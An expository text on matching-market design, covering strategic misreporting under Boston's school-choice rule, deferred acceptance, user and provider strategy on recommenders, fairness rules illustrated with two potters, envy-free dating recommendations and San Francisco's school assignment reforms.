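Boston's public school district used to assign places in rounds, and each acceptance was final. It first gave each school's places to pupils who had listed that school first, in order of priority, then considered second choices for the remaining places, then third choices, and so on. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues explain that a pupil who missed their first choice could find their second choice already filled by pupils who had listed it first.

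The chain market is an example of this if X, Y and Z are schools and their rankings are priorities. Pupil a lists their true preferences, so they apply to X first and lose to b. By then Y has given its place to c, so a ends up at Z, their last choice, despite having top priority at Y. Pupil a would have got into Y by listing it first.

The district's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools to improve their chance of getting their "first choice". A parents' group in the city's West Zone gave more detailed advice, telling its members they could either rank first a school they liked that had places to spare, or rank a popular school first and a safe one second.

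This advice let the researchers look for mistakes without knowing what families really wanted. If more pupils list a school first than it has places, nobody who lists it second can get in. Listing two such schools first and second wastes the second choice, whatever the family's preferences.

Some parents clearly knew this. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school in the West Zone, had 50 places. In the lists for 2001–02, 151 families listed it first and only 45 listed it second. Families applying to schools that served the whole city had no neighbourhood group to advise them, and more often made the mistake of listing a popular school second. The Timilty middle school had 263 places and 618 first-choice applicants, yet 536 other families listed it second.

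Of the 15,135 pupils in the study, 2,910 (19%) listed two oversubscribed schools at the top. The district could not give 782 of these pupils any school on their list, and 63 of those would have got one by deleting the second school. This number is small, but it covers only one kind of mistake and one way to correct it. High school applicants were the most affected, as 46 of the 204 who made the mistake and got no place would have got one by deleting the second school.

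The damage was hard to see because between 77% and 86% of pupils, depending on their grade, got the school they had listed first. But some families had listed a school first only because they expected to get in. When the researchers ran deferred acceptance on the same lists, the share of elementary pupils who got their stated first choice fell from 77.9% to 73.7%, so a district that judged the two rules by this figure would have kept the old one.

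In July 2005, the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that families should be able to list their true choices without risk, and that the change would reduce harm to parents who did not strategise well. School officials also expected to give parents simpler advice and to learn from the lists which schools people really wanted. They had considered another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, which lets pupils trade their priorities. Payzant objected that some priorities, such as having a sibling at a school, should not be traded.

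### Who gains from a rule that rewards strategy

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) model a city with two kinds of families. Sincere families list their true preferences, while sophisticated ones choose the list that will do best given what everyone else submits. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes under Boston's old rule are the stable matchings of an altered market in which sincere families lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice.

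The chain market again shows the effect. Suppose a and b are sophisticated and c is sincere:

| Pupil | Old rule, all honest | Old rule, only c honest | Old rule, all sophisticated | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Z, last choice | Y, second | Y, second | Y, second |
| b | X, first | X, first | Z, second | Z, second |
| c | Y, first | Z, last choice | X, second | X, second |

When only c is honest, a lists Y first and takes the place c wanted. By then b has taken X, where c had top priority, so c gets their last choice. Pupil b does better than under deferred acceptance.

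In general, sophisticated families do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old rule as they would under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone group asked the district to give parents more information instead of changing the algorithm. If every family were sophisticated, however, no pupil would lose from switching to deferred acceptance.

In the model, the old rule can help some sincere pupils. A sincere pupil who lists a school first can get in ahead of another sincere pupil who has higher priority there but lists it second. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, study large markets where many pupils share the same priority. They find that many pupils prefer the old rule and many prefer deferred acceptance, among both the sincere and the sophisticated. The change of rule is therefore hard to defend as a gain for all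 uninformed families. A better defence is that a child's school should not depend on whether the parents know which schools are oversubscribed.

Pupils could do badly under the Boston mechanism even if every family were sophisticated. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) considers 1,000 pupils and 1,000 schools. The average pupil gets about their 7th choice if everyone is honest, but about their 145th in one equilibrium. When all families are sophisticated, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable matchings, and the worst of them for pupils is the one that deferred acceptance produces when schools propose. Simulations by Ashlagi and colleagues suggest that this result is fragile, since adding one school to a market of that size removes most of the gap between the best and worst stable matchings.

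### Misreporting when honesty is safe

Under a strategy-proof rule, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but they may not realise or believe this. Even in the residency match, where applicants have strong reason to learn the rules, some misreport. Rees-Jones's *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) reports a survey of American medical students in which about 17% said they had not ranked programmes in their true order of preference, though not all of them were trying to manipulate the match.

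In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) measured misreporting more directly. They gave 1,714 medical students who had just been through the match a similar task with money at stake. The payments determined the correct order of outcomes, so they could compare each student's list with it. 23% of the students misreported.

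Other laboratory experiments have found even more misreporting. Hoshino and colleagues cite a review in which between 30% and 70% of participants were honest under deferred acceptance. They also describe an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten that compared deferred acceptance with a modified version. The modified version identifies applicants who temporarily hold a place, cause someone else's rejection, and then lose the place. It removes their proposals for those places and runs the procedure again, which can help some applicants but can make the matching unstable. Although this version is not strategy-proof, 65% to 70% of participants were honest under it, compared with 45% to 55% under ordinary deferred acceptance.

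An applicant who leaves out a hospital that would never have taken them loses nothing. But one who leaves out a long shot may lose a place they would have got, because no matching rule can give them a programme they did not list. Families who wrongly believe they have to play safe can therefore still hurt themselves under deferred acceptance. This weakens the case for strategy-proofness but does not defeat it, because "list your true order" is correct advice for everyone, whereas good advice under Boston's old rule depended on what other families were doing.

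### Language models as applicants

People may hand such decisions to AI agents, which might understand the rules better. In the study where language models negotiated for job seekers and companies, Hoshino and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings under five matching rules. In the prompts, they gave each agent its principal's true ranking, everyone else's preferences, and a description of the rule, but did not tell it whether honesty was the best strategy.

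In the two markets that allow a direct comparison with people, the agents were honest about 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, and people about 55%. Under the modified version, which is not strategy-proof, the agents' rate fell to 87% and people's rose to 70%.

Under Boston's old rule, the agents often lied, and lying often got them a better place. Under a simple rule where applicants choose in random order, the honesty rate was 99% to 100%. Top trading cycles is also strategy-proof, but Gemini's honesty rate under it was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the modified version of deferred acceptance. Top trading cycles may have been too complicated for the model to work out that honesty was safe.

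GPT-5.2 was less honest when the prompt described job seekers and companies than when it described pupils or nursery places, even though the preferences and rules were the same. The agents sometimes named the matching rule or its best strategy in their reasoning without having been told either, so they may have been recalling published advice rather than working out the answer.

These were small markets with complete information, which makes profitable lies easier to find, and real applicants know much less. Still, if agents like these became common, any family with one could manipulate a flawed rule such as Boston's. Only the best-informed parents did this before, and families without an agent would be worse off.

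### When behaviour is the report

Most recommenders treat a click, a like or the time someone spends on an item as a report of what that person wants. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines naive users as those who do whatever benefits them most now, and strategic users as those who maximise their total benefit over time, taking into account how their behaviour affects later recommendations.

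Suppose someone would enjoy a cat video, worth 1 to them, but expects that watching it will make each of their next 20 recommendations worse by 0.2. Watching would gain them 1 and lose them 4, so a strategic user skips the video. The recommender then treats this person as someone who does not like cat videos.

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect what they heard during the sessions.

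Half the participants in the experiment were told that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, a third of the participants heard that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third heard that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third heard nothing new.

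Those who had heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The group that heard nothing fell in between. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spend roughly 18% less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm more about their taste.

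The first result could partly reflect obedience, because telling people that likes matter is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour that the instructions had not mentioned. The group told about listening time gave fewer likes than the group told nothing. But those participants could have inferred that likes mattered less. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to attribute to obedience, since participants did not know that others had been told something different.

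One result fits the theory less well. If people change their behaviour to get better recommendations, learning how the algorithm works should affect behaviour more among those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Participants may have brought habits from other music services, where they already expected their likes to affect their recommendations.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% described behaving strategically on real platforms, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it classed as strategic varied across ten separate sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The individual answers are more informative. Some people avoided liking a song they enjoyed because they did not want more like it. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. One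 participant hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music.

That thumbs-up was false as a statement about the song, but it gave useful information about the listener's taste. Under a matching rule, participants answer a precise question, so it is clear what an honest answer would be. A like can mean either "I enjoyed this" or "show me more of this", so people who use the button in different ways may all be honest.

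Strategic behaviour by users also makes it harder for an operator to compare two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that users may click more under a new algorithm because they dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct them. An operator that counts clicks would mistake those clicks for approval.

Music is a low-stakes case, and the experiment does not show how people behave on a job site. Job seekers have more to gain from good recommendations, but also more to lose from a failed attempt to influence them. Someone who ignores a decent vacancy to see better ones may miss the only job they could have got.

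### Providers who shape what the recommender sees

Providers often have more practice at manipulation than consumers, and more ways to do it. Hosseini and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who create an artificial shortage to push up fares, and schools that deter unwanted pupils by raising fees or requiring uniforms. The drivers change the apparent supply and the schools change what pupils want, without submitting a false ranking, so a rule that removed the incentive to submit one would not stop either.

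The listing is often the easiest thing to change on a recommender. Suppose 2% of seekers who see a vacancy click on it, and a vaguer, more flattering title raises this to 3%. Part of LinkedIn's score multiplies the employer's bid by the predicted chance of a click, so the new title raises that part as much as a 50% higher bid would. The employer moves up the list even though seekers get a worse description of the job. The part of the score that predicts relevance can limit this, but only if the title does not also inflate the predicted relevance.

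Providers can also change whom they accept. A recommender that learns a host's preferences from the guests they turn down gives the host a reason to avoid recorded refusals. A host who expects to lose rank for refusing guests might mark the room as unavailable instead. The site then records no refusal and learns nothing about which guests the host wants. Similarly, a score that rewards candidates for replying to recruiters encourages them to reply even when they aren't interested in the job.

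Roth's theorem suggests that an operator that wants stable outcomes cannot remove every such temptation from both sides, even if everyone could state their preferences exactly, so it may have to choose which side to protect. The argument from Boston favours protecting the side that is less able to learn the rules. On a job site, this will usually be the seekers, because a large employer, unlike a person looking for work, can pay someone to test different listings.

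### Can a learning recommender be strategy-proof?

A recommender that ignores behaviour is trivially strategy-proof. If it shows everyone the same list, no user can get better recommendations by pretending to like something, but the recommender also learns nothing about its users.

For songs, a recommender could in principle learn from users and still be strategy-proof. If listeners could rank all songs in the order they wanted to hear them, and the service played them in that order, nobody would gain by lying, because playing a song for one listener doesn't stop others from hearing it. Real services fall short of this because they have to guess preferences from ambiguous signals and may have aims of their own. The person who skips the cat video is trying to prevent a wrong inference rather than compete with other users.

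Honest behaviour is harder to guarantee with jobs because places are limited. Deferred acceptance with seekers proposing would make it safe for them to submit honest rankings in a single round, but a site that learns also uses their behaviour to decide what to show them later. If applying for a modest job makes the site show someone only modest jobs from then on, they have a reason not to apply for one that would suit them. The proof that proposers can safely be honest does not cover this case, because it assumes that a list affects only one match.

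Full strategy-proofness is therefore probably too much to ask of a recommender that learns from behaviour. An operator could instead limit how much anyone can gain. Let u be the immediate benefit of an action, and suppose that the action changes the value of each of the next T recommendations by d. The total effect is

u + Td.

In the cat video example, this total is 1 − 20 × 0.2 = −3, so the user skips a video they would enjoy. If the operator limited the effect of one click so that d could never exceed 0.01 in either direction, the total would be at least 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8, and the user would watch. The recommender would then need more clicks to detect a real change in taste. The limit would also have to cover repeated actions, because a user could otherwise shift the recommendations by skipping many videos.

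Another weaker condition is freedom from regret, which Hoshino and colleagues attribute to the modified version of deferred acceptance. Under this condition, an honest applicant who has seen the result can never be certain that a particular lie would have done better. This may help explain why people were so honest under that rule. But it is a poor standard for a recommender, because an operator could meet it by telling users as little as possible. Users who cannot see how the system works cannot be certain that a lie would have helped them, but they may still be losing out to those who have worked it out.

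Giving people a clearer way to say what they want would leave them less reason to behave strategically. A service could have separate buttons for "I enjoyed this" and "show me more of this", so that nobody had to use one to mean the other. Cen and colleagues suggest that involving users in this way could make them more willing to cooperate with the algorithm. These options would do less to restrain providers, who often want a higher rank whether or not they suit the consumer.

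An operator could also test for the unfairness that worried Boston's school officials by explaining its algorithm to a random group of users and checking whether they then got better recommendations than everyone else. Cen and colleagues showed that such information changes behaviour, but did not test whether the change leaves users better off. If the informed group did much better, people who simply used the site would be losing out because they did not know how the algorithm worked, as Boston families did when they listed the Timilty second.

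## Fairness to providers and fairness to consumers

A site where no one loses by being honest can still leave many providers unseen. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, built a prototype recommender for scientific preprints. When it chose papers based only on what each reader was likely to prefer, more than 47% of the papers had almost no chance of being shown to anyone, even with as many readers as papers.

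Researchers have proposed several rules for sharing attention more fairly among providers without neglecting consumers. Although these rules are all called fair, they can lead to different recommendations in the same market.

### Five rules for two potters

Suppose a craft site has twelve shoppers and two potters, one established and one new, and shows each shopper one potter. Each recommendation has a value, which counts equally as a benefit to the shopper and to the potter. All twelve shoppers value the established potter at 7. Six of them value the new potter at 6, and the other six at 1. If the site shows every shopper their favourite, no one sees the new potter.

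One remedy is to guarantee every provider a minimum exposure, as the algorithm in *FairRec* (2020) does. The maximin share is the most exposure an operator could guarantee to all providers at once, which is six shoppers here. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, 2022) describes guaranteeing a fraction of that share. If the fraction is one third, the new potter gets two shoppers. FairRec also limits envy among consumers. If one consumer would rather have another's list, removing a single item from that list must end the envy, as it always does when every list has only one item.

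Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, make exposure proportional to merit. For any two groups of items, they require

E₁ / M₁ = E₂ / M₂

where E is a group's average exposure and M is its merit. In their experiments, merit is average relevance to users, though an operator could choose another measure. The potters' averages are 7 and 3.5, so the established potter gets eight shoppers and the new one gets four.

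Greenwood and colleagues measure a provider's benefit as a share of what it would get if every consumer saw it, and make the lowest share as high as possible. Among the ways of doing this, they choose the one that is best for the worst-off consumer. If the new potter gets five shoppers who like the work, it receives 30 out of a possible 42 (71%), while the established potter receives 49 out of 84 (58%). With four shoppers, the new potter would receive only 57%, so the lowest share would fall.

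Another approach is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, apply it to dating sites. They choose the lists that one side sees to maximise the product of the benefits to the people listed. For the potters, the product is highest when each has six shoppers, at 42 × 36 = 1,512, compared with 49 × 30 = 1,470 if the new potter has five. Unlike with a weighted sum, the choice of units doesn't affect which outcome comes first, because doubling all of one potter's figures doubles every product.

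Tomita and Yokoyama also describe double envy-freeness up to one match, which Freeman and colleagues proposed in 2021 for markets where people on both sides can have several partners. It allows someone to envy another person on their own side only if the envy would end once the other person lost one match. Suppose the new potter has three shoppers, worth 18. The established potter's nine shoppers would be worth 24 to the new potter, or 18 without one of those who like the new work, so the condition holds. If one of the new potter's three shoppers went to the established potter instead, the new potter's shoppers would be worth 12. The established potter's would be worth 24 to the new potter even after the removal, so the condition would fail. The condition also applies to shoppers, but it has no effect when each has only one match, as *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* (2022) notes.

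Where a rule allows several outcomes, the table gives the one that is best for the shoppers.

| Rule | Shoppers who see the new potter | Benefit to established potter | Benefit to new potter | Benefit to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite | 0 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Minimum exposure of two | 2 | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Envy-free up to one match | 3 | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 4 | 56 | 24 | 80 |
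| Best for the worst-off | 5 | 49 | 30 | 79 |
| Highest product | 6 | 42 | 36 | 78 |

The order of the rules can change with the fraction the operator picks. If it were one instead of one third, the minimum exposure would also be six shoppers.

Even giving the new potter six of the twelve shoppers lowers the shoppers' total by only 6 points out of 84, because half of the twelve like both potters almost equally. If all twelve valued the new potter at 1, the same split would lower the total by 36.

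### The price of provider fairness

Greenwood and colleagues study how this cost depends on consumers' tastes. Let w_ij be the benefit of recommending provider j to consumer i, which both of them receive, and let ρ_ij be the probability that the site makes this recommendation. Each consumer gets one recommendation. The normalised utilities are

U_i = Σ_j ρ_ij w_ij / max_j w_ij for consumer i, and

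I_j = Σ_i ρ_ij w_ij / Σ_i w_ij for provider j.

Consumer i's utility, U_i, is 1 if they always see their favourite provider, and provider j's utility, I_j, is 1 if every consumer sees it. Let I* be the highest utility the operator can give the worst-off provider. The operator maximises the lowest U_i while keeping every I_j at or above γI*, where γ ranges from 0 (no floor) to 1 (the strictest possible floor). The price of provider fairness is how much the worst-off consumer's utility falls as γ goes from 0 to 1.

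When consumers have opposed tastes, a recommender can be fair to two providers without making consumers worse off. Suppose half the consumers value the first provider at 0.99 and the second at 0.01, and the other half the reverse. If everyone sees their favourite, each provider gets 99% of the benefit it would get from being shown to everybody.

If all consumers value the first provider at 0.99 and the second at 0.01, every visit that goes to the second provider is a loss to a consumer. Let s be the share of visits that go to the second provider. Then

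I₂ = s and U = 1 − s + s/99.

Each percentage point that goes to the second provider takes almost a full point from consumers. The strictest floor divides visits equally and leaves everyone with about half of what their favourite would give them.

Real markets lie between these extremes. Suppose consumers value their favourite provider at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Fairness to providers then causes consumers no loss when the two tastes are equally common. The loss rises to about 20% when three quarters of consumers share a favourite, 30% when nine tenths do, and 37.5% when everybody does. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, with any number of providers and two groups of consumers with exactly opposite tastes, the loss shrinks as the groups become closer in size.

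They conclude that an operator should guarantee providers a minimum share of attention across the whole population instead of within each part of the market. If a music service guaranteed every jazz musician a minimum share of jazz fans' attention, it would be dividing the attention of people with similar tastes, and this would worsen their recommendations more than a guarantee across all listeners would.

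Greenwood and colleagues assume in their model that the consumer and provider benefit equally from a recommendation. They expect the loss from imposing fairness to be larger, perhaps without limit, when the benefits differ. The benefits would often differ on a job site, where the employer that gains most from an application may be one the job seeker would hardly consider.

### Consumers the site barely knows

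A floor for providers can be especially hard on new consumers. Suppose there are three equally large groups of consumers. The first values three providers at 1, 0.02 and 0.01, and the second values them at 0.01, 0.02 and 1. The third has just joined. Half of its members have the first group's tastes and half have the second's, but the site does not know who has which, so it assigns every newcomer the average of the two groups' values, which is 0.505, 0.02 and 0.505.

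Without a floor, the site can show newcomers the first and last providers equally often, and each newcomer gets about half of what their favourite would give them. But the middle provider, whom nobody likes much, gets no consumers. Under the strictest floor, the site has to send it some. Sending newcomers appears to sacrifice the least, because the site estimates that they like each of the other two providers only half as much as the people who love that provider do. The site therefore shows newcomers only the middle provider, and they get 2% of what their favourite would give them. If the site knew their tastes, they would get 51% under the same floor.

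Greenwood and colleagues prove that the loss from such wrong estimates can come arbitrarily close to 100% under the strictest floor. Without a floor, the operator can keep it to at most 50%. Aiming to help the worst-off consumer does not prevent the larger loss, because in cases like this one the floor prevents the operator from treating newcomers better.

They then tested how often this happens, using the preprint server arXiv. They inferred authors' interests from 139,308 computer science papers posted before 2020, then used text similarity to score how well 14,307 papers from 2020 suited each author. The scores helped predict which papers the authors later cited. In each run, they drew 200 papers and 500 authors at random and computed the best recommendations under floors of different strictness.

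Floors of up to about 90% of the strictest possible level did little harm to the worst-off reader, but the harm rose steeply above that level. It was also greater among readers with similar interests, as the theorem predicts.

To imitate new users, the researchers then ignored what they knew about a random tenth of the readers. Strict floors did not increase the average harm from misestimation in this test, partly because the worst-off newcomers already got such poor recommendations without a floor that adding one could do them little further harm. When these readers' tastes were known, a strict floor substantially lowered their utility. The test therefore shows that the theorem's worst case is not typical of this data, but it does not show that the site served new readers well.

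### Ten recommendations instead of one

Few sites show a consumer only one item. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested longer lists on film ratings, Amazon reviews and a simulated market. Even the strictest floor barely reduced consumers' average utility when each consumer received one recommendation, but it reduced it by 15–25% when each received ten.

In the simulated market of 1,000 consumers and 1,000 providers, the strictest floor gives every provider one consumer if each consumer gets one recommendation, and ten if each gets ten. It is harder to find ten people who like an obscure provider than to find one, so longer lists can make more consumers give up something they would have preferred. Seputis and colleagues also point out that consumers' losses add up over all ten places on the list.

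These results are not directly comparable with those for preprints, which concern the worst-off reader instead of the average one. Seputis and colleagues also measure the floor in appearances and assume that every place on a list gets the same attention. On a real page, an operator could meet such a floor by putting unpopular providers in tenth place, which would harm consumers less but also help providers less.

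A moderate floor might even help the operator. In simulations where providers had limited stock, it often increased the share of stock sold because popular providers sold out less quickly. The total value of sales also rose, but the researchers had assumed that less popular providers sell more valuable goods, so this is weak evidence about real shops.

Average utility can also hide unfairness among consumers. Some groups' recommendations were 20–40% less relevant than those of better-served groups. Seputis and colleagues reduced this gap by minimising the average loss among the worst-served groups instead of among all consumers. An operator can therefore combine a floor for providers with protection for consumers who have unusual tastes, although the floor still makes recommendations less relevant to consumers.

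### Should exposure be equal?

The case for equal exposure begins with providers' income. *FairRec* argues that exposure often determines how much people earn when they depend on a platform for their living. This is plausible for a potter who finds every customer through one site, but less so for a musician who earns most of their money from concerts.

The operator also controls who gets exposure, and ranking by relevance can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in income. If all twelve shoppers valued the established potter at 7 and the new one at 6, the new potter would still get no shoppers. Wang and Joachims note that such rankings can lead to a winner-take-all market.

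These points support giving every provider some exposure. The case for equal exposure also requires that no difference between providers justifies unequal shares, which is hard to accept. If shoppers know both potters' work and most of them prefer one, the site has a good reason to show that potter more often. Exposure proportional to merit allows for such differences, but it depends on a fair measure of merit. A site that judges merit by past clicks will underrate providers it has rarely shown.

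A more basic objection is that exposure helps a provider only if it leads to a match. Suppose the site gives each potter six shoppers, but sends the new potter the six who value the work at 1. Exposure is equal, but the new potter's benefit is only 6 when it could have been 36, and the shoppers' total falls to 48 when it could have been 78. *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* notes that *FairRec* assumes producers are indifferent between customers, which can hide losses like the new potter's. On a job site, exposure to unsuitable people can even harm an employer, who has to read applications that don't lead to a hire.

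Wang and Joachims call exposure a prerequisite for benefits such as revenue. This more modest claim withstands the objection, because a provider cannot get matches without being seen. Counting exposure is also more practical, because the operator knows how often it has shown a provider but can only predict how many matches will follow. Those predictions are least reliable for new providers. A minimum exposure therefore makes most sense while the operator is still learning which consumers a provider suits. After that, matches are a better measure of how well the operator treats the provider.

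### Sharing matches on a dating site

Tomita and Yokoyama measure benefit by the number of matches a person gets. In their model, two people match if each contacts the other, and the chance of contact depends on how much a person likes the other and how high the other appears on their list. A person envies someone on the same side if they would get more matches by taking that person's places on everyone's lists.

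Suppose two men like the same woman, who would choose the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.9 if she sees them. She always looks at the top of her list, but looks at the second place only half the time. If the site always puts the first man on top, the expected number of matches is 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. Her slightly weaker preference for the second man then halves his expected matches, from the 0.9 he would have in the first man's place to 0.45, so he envies the first man. If the site alternates the two, neither has reason to envy the other, and the expected number of matches is 1.425.

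Tomita and Yokoyama compared lists that aim for the most matches with lists that aim for the highest product of expected matches. They simulated markets with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, and varied how much people agreed about who was attractive. They also estimated the preferences of 200 men and 200 women from their behaviour on a Japanese dating site. An envious pair is a person and someone they envy.

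| Market | Matches, aiming for most matches | Envious pairs | Matches, aiming for highest product | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, independent tastes | 136.4 | 21 | 136.0 | 0.1 |
| Simulated, mostly shared tastes | 90.5 | 2,465 | 79.6 | 2 |
| Japanese dating site | 111.4 | 765 | 90.4 | 45 |

Removing almost all envy reduced matches by less than 1% when tastes were independent and by 12% when people mostly agreed. Greenwood and colleagues found the same pattern in the loss caused by a provider floor. On the Japanese data, the reduction was 19%. But ranking people only by how much the person reading the list would like them produced far fewer matches (60.1) and far more envious pairs (4,511), so many sites could probably increase matches and reduce envy at the same time.

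No real users saw these lists, and the results assume that the estimated preferences are correct. Tomita and Yokoyama prove that their method removes all envy if people look only at the first place on a list. If people look at more places, some envy may remain, but it is provably small as long as everyone has enough people with similar prospects on their own side of the market.

An operator can also choose a compromise by maximising, for the people who appear on each side's lists, the sum of

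U^α

where U is a person's expected number of matches and α is between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this simply counts matches. As α approaches 0, it favours people with few matches more and more, and ends up choosing the same lists as the product.

Freedom from envy does not make everyone equally successful. Someone few people like would get few matches even in someone else's place, so they may have nobody to envy. On the Japanese data, the method reduced inequality but did not eliminate it. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of matches, fell from 0.52 to 0.38 on one side and from 0.60 to 0.48 on the other.

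### No justified envy

Fairness in school choice requires only that there is no justified envy, meaning that no pupil loses a place to someone with lower priority. This protects pupils' claims to places but does not equalise outcomes between schools. If the two potters were schools with room for twelve pupils each, and only twelve pupils applied, all of them could go to the established school without justified envy, leaving the new school empty.

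A match that is fair to one side can seem unfair when the other side has interests too. In *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching*, Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues (2025) consider doctors who do not mind where they work and hospitals that all rank the doctors in the same order. One hospital could get all the best doctors and another all the worst. No doctor would envy another, but the second hospital would feel badly treated.

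One might try to protect the hospitals by requiring that they, too, be free of envy up to one doctor. But this can conflict with the doctors' claims. In an example that Igarashi and colleagues discuss, four doctors all prefer the first of two hospitals:

| Doctor | Value to first hospital | Value to second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

No assignment satisfies both standards. The second hospital needs doctor 1 or doctor 2, because otherwise it would envy the first hospital even after one of those two left. If it gets doctor 2, the first hospital needs at least one of doctors 3 and 4, because doctor 1 alone is worth 3 to it, while the other three doctors would be worth 4 even without the best of them. If the first hospital gets doctor 3, doctor 2 has justified envy, because doctor 2 would rather work at the first hospital, which prefers doctor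 2 to doctor 3.

Igarashi and colleagues solve this by weakening the standard for hospitals. When a hospital compares its doctors with another's, it leaves out the other hospital's doctors who strictly prefer to be there. It may still envy the rest, but removing one of them must end that envy. They prove that some assignment always meets this standard, leaves no doctor with justified envy, is Pareto efficient for the two sides together, and gives any two hospitals numbers of doctors that differ by at most one. Their algorithm finds such an assignment, and no group of doctors can all gain by misreporting their preferences.

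In the example, the first hospital can take doctors 1 and 2, leaving the second with doctors 3 and 4, who are worth nothing to it. The second hospital has no justified complaint, because all four doctors would rather work at the first. The weaker standard prevents one hospital from getting all the best doctors by luck when doctors are indifferent between hospitals, but it gives little protection to a hospital where nobody wants to work.

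*Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2025) uses a measure of total welfare for one side and freedom from envy for the other when assigning teaching assistants to courses. Most of its algorithms require each course to grade its candidates without ties, so they would be hard to apply where a provider cannot tell many consumers apart.

### San Francisco's schools

An assignment can meet a formal standard of fairness and still fail to do what a city wants. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied the system that assigned pupils to public schools in San Francisco. The designers of such algorithms hoped to promote transparency, equity and community, but the school district voted to stop using its algorithm and redesign the system because the algorithm was not promoting educational equity in practice.

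Robertson and colleagues argue that student assignment algorithms rest on assumptions that do not hold in real cities, including that pupils start out with preferences over all schools and that they report them truthfully. Strategy-proofness encourages truthful reporting, but it cannot help a family that has never heard of a school that would suit their child.

Segregation did not fall as San Francisco's school district had hoped. Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, quotes a study by Lo, Mentzer and colleagues, who have worked with the district since 2019. They report that segregation is rising again in public schools across the United States and that district-wide choice has largely failed to reverse this trend in places like San Francisco.

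The absence of justified envy doesn't rule out segregation. Suppose families in each half of a divided city apply mostly to nearby schools, where they also have priority. Every child might get into their first choice, so there would be no justified envy, but the schools would be as divided as the neighbourhoods.

Lo and colleagues used past applications to simulate other policies. One limits families' choice to a zone and reserves places at each school for particular groups of pupils. This put fewer pupils from racial minorities in high-poverty schools and kept pupils close to home. Another keeps choice across the whole district, with reserved places and priority for those who live nearby. It could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict where their child would go. No policy was best in every respect, so the district had to decide which goals mattered most.

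The study informed a zone-based policy that the district approved in 2020, but families never got to use it. According to *SFUSD Pushes Back Enrollment Overhaul* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, the old system of citywide choice remains in place for the 2026–27 school year. In an April 2026 letter to families, the district called its enrolment system "a pain point for many families" (SFUSD, 2026).

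In October 2026, the school board voted to guarantee every elementary school child a place in a neighbourhood school, ending its elementary school lottery (Boehm, 2026, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*). The vote was 5–2, although parents had shown more support for an alternative that preserved more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). Some families had asked the district to slow down, warning that its options did not address inequities in underserved neighbourhoods (Maxwell, 2026, *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*).

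The lottery has not ended yet. According to the district's announcement, which Roth reproduces, the board will take its final vote on April 13, 2027, and the new system will start with pupils enrolling for 2028–29. Families will still be able to apply to citywide programmes, such as language schools. The district argues that a child's school "should not come down to luck" and plans to invest first in the neighbourhoods it has served worst.

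Under a neighbourhood guarantee, a child's school depends on where the family can afford to live instead of the luck of a lottery. The guarantee would also leave very little justified envy, because children who live near a school would have priority there over children from elsewhere. A family near a weak school could lose its chance of a place at most of the better schools without any complaint that counts as justified envy.

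## Requirements that cannot all be met

A rule against justified envy protects pupils who have priority, but it can stop two other pupils from making a swap they would both prefer. This happens in the chain market if X, Y and Z are schools with one place each. X ranks the pupils c, b, a, while Y ranks them a, c, b and Z ranks them a, b, c.

| Pupil | Ranking | Deferred acceptance | After a and c swap |
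|---|---|---|---|
| a | X, Y, Z | Y, second choice | X, first choice |
| b | X, Z, Y | Z, second choice | Z, second choice |
| c | Y, X, Z | X, second choice | Y, first choice |

Deferred acceptance gives pupils a, b and c their second choices. If a and c swapped places, each would get their first choice and b would stay at Z. But a would then hold a place at X, where b has higher priority, and b prefers X to Z, so b and X would be a blocking pair.

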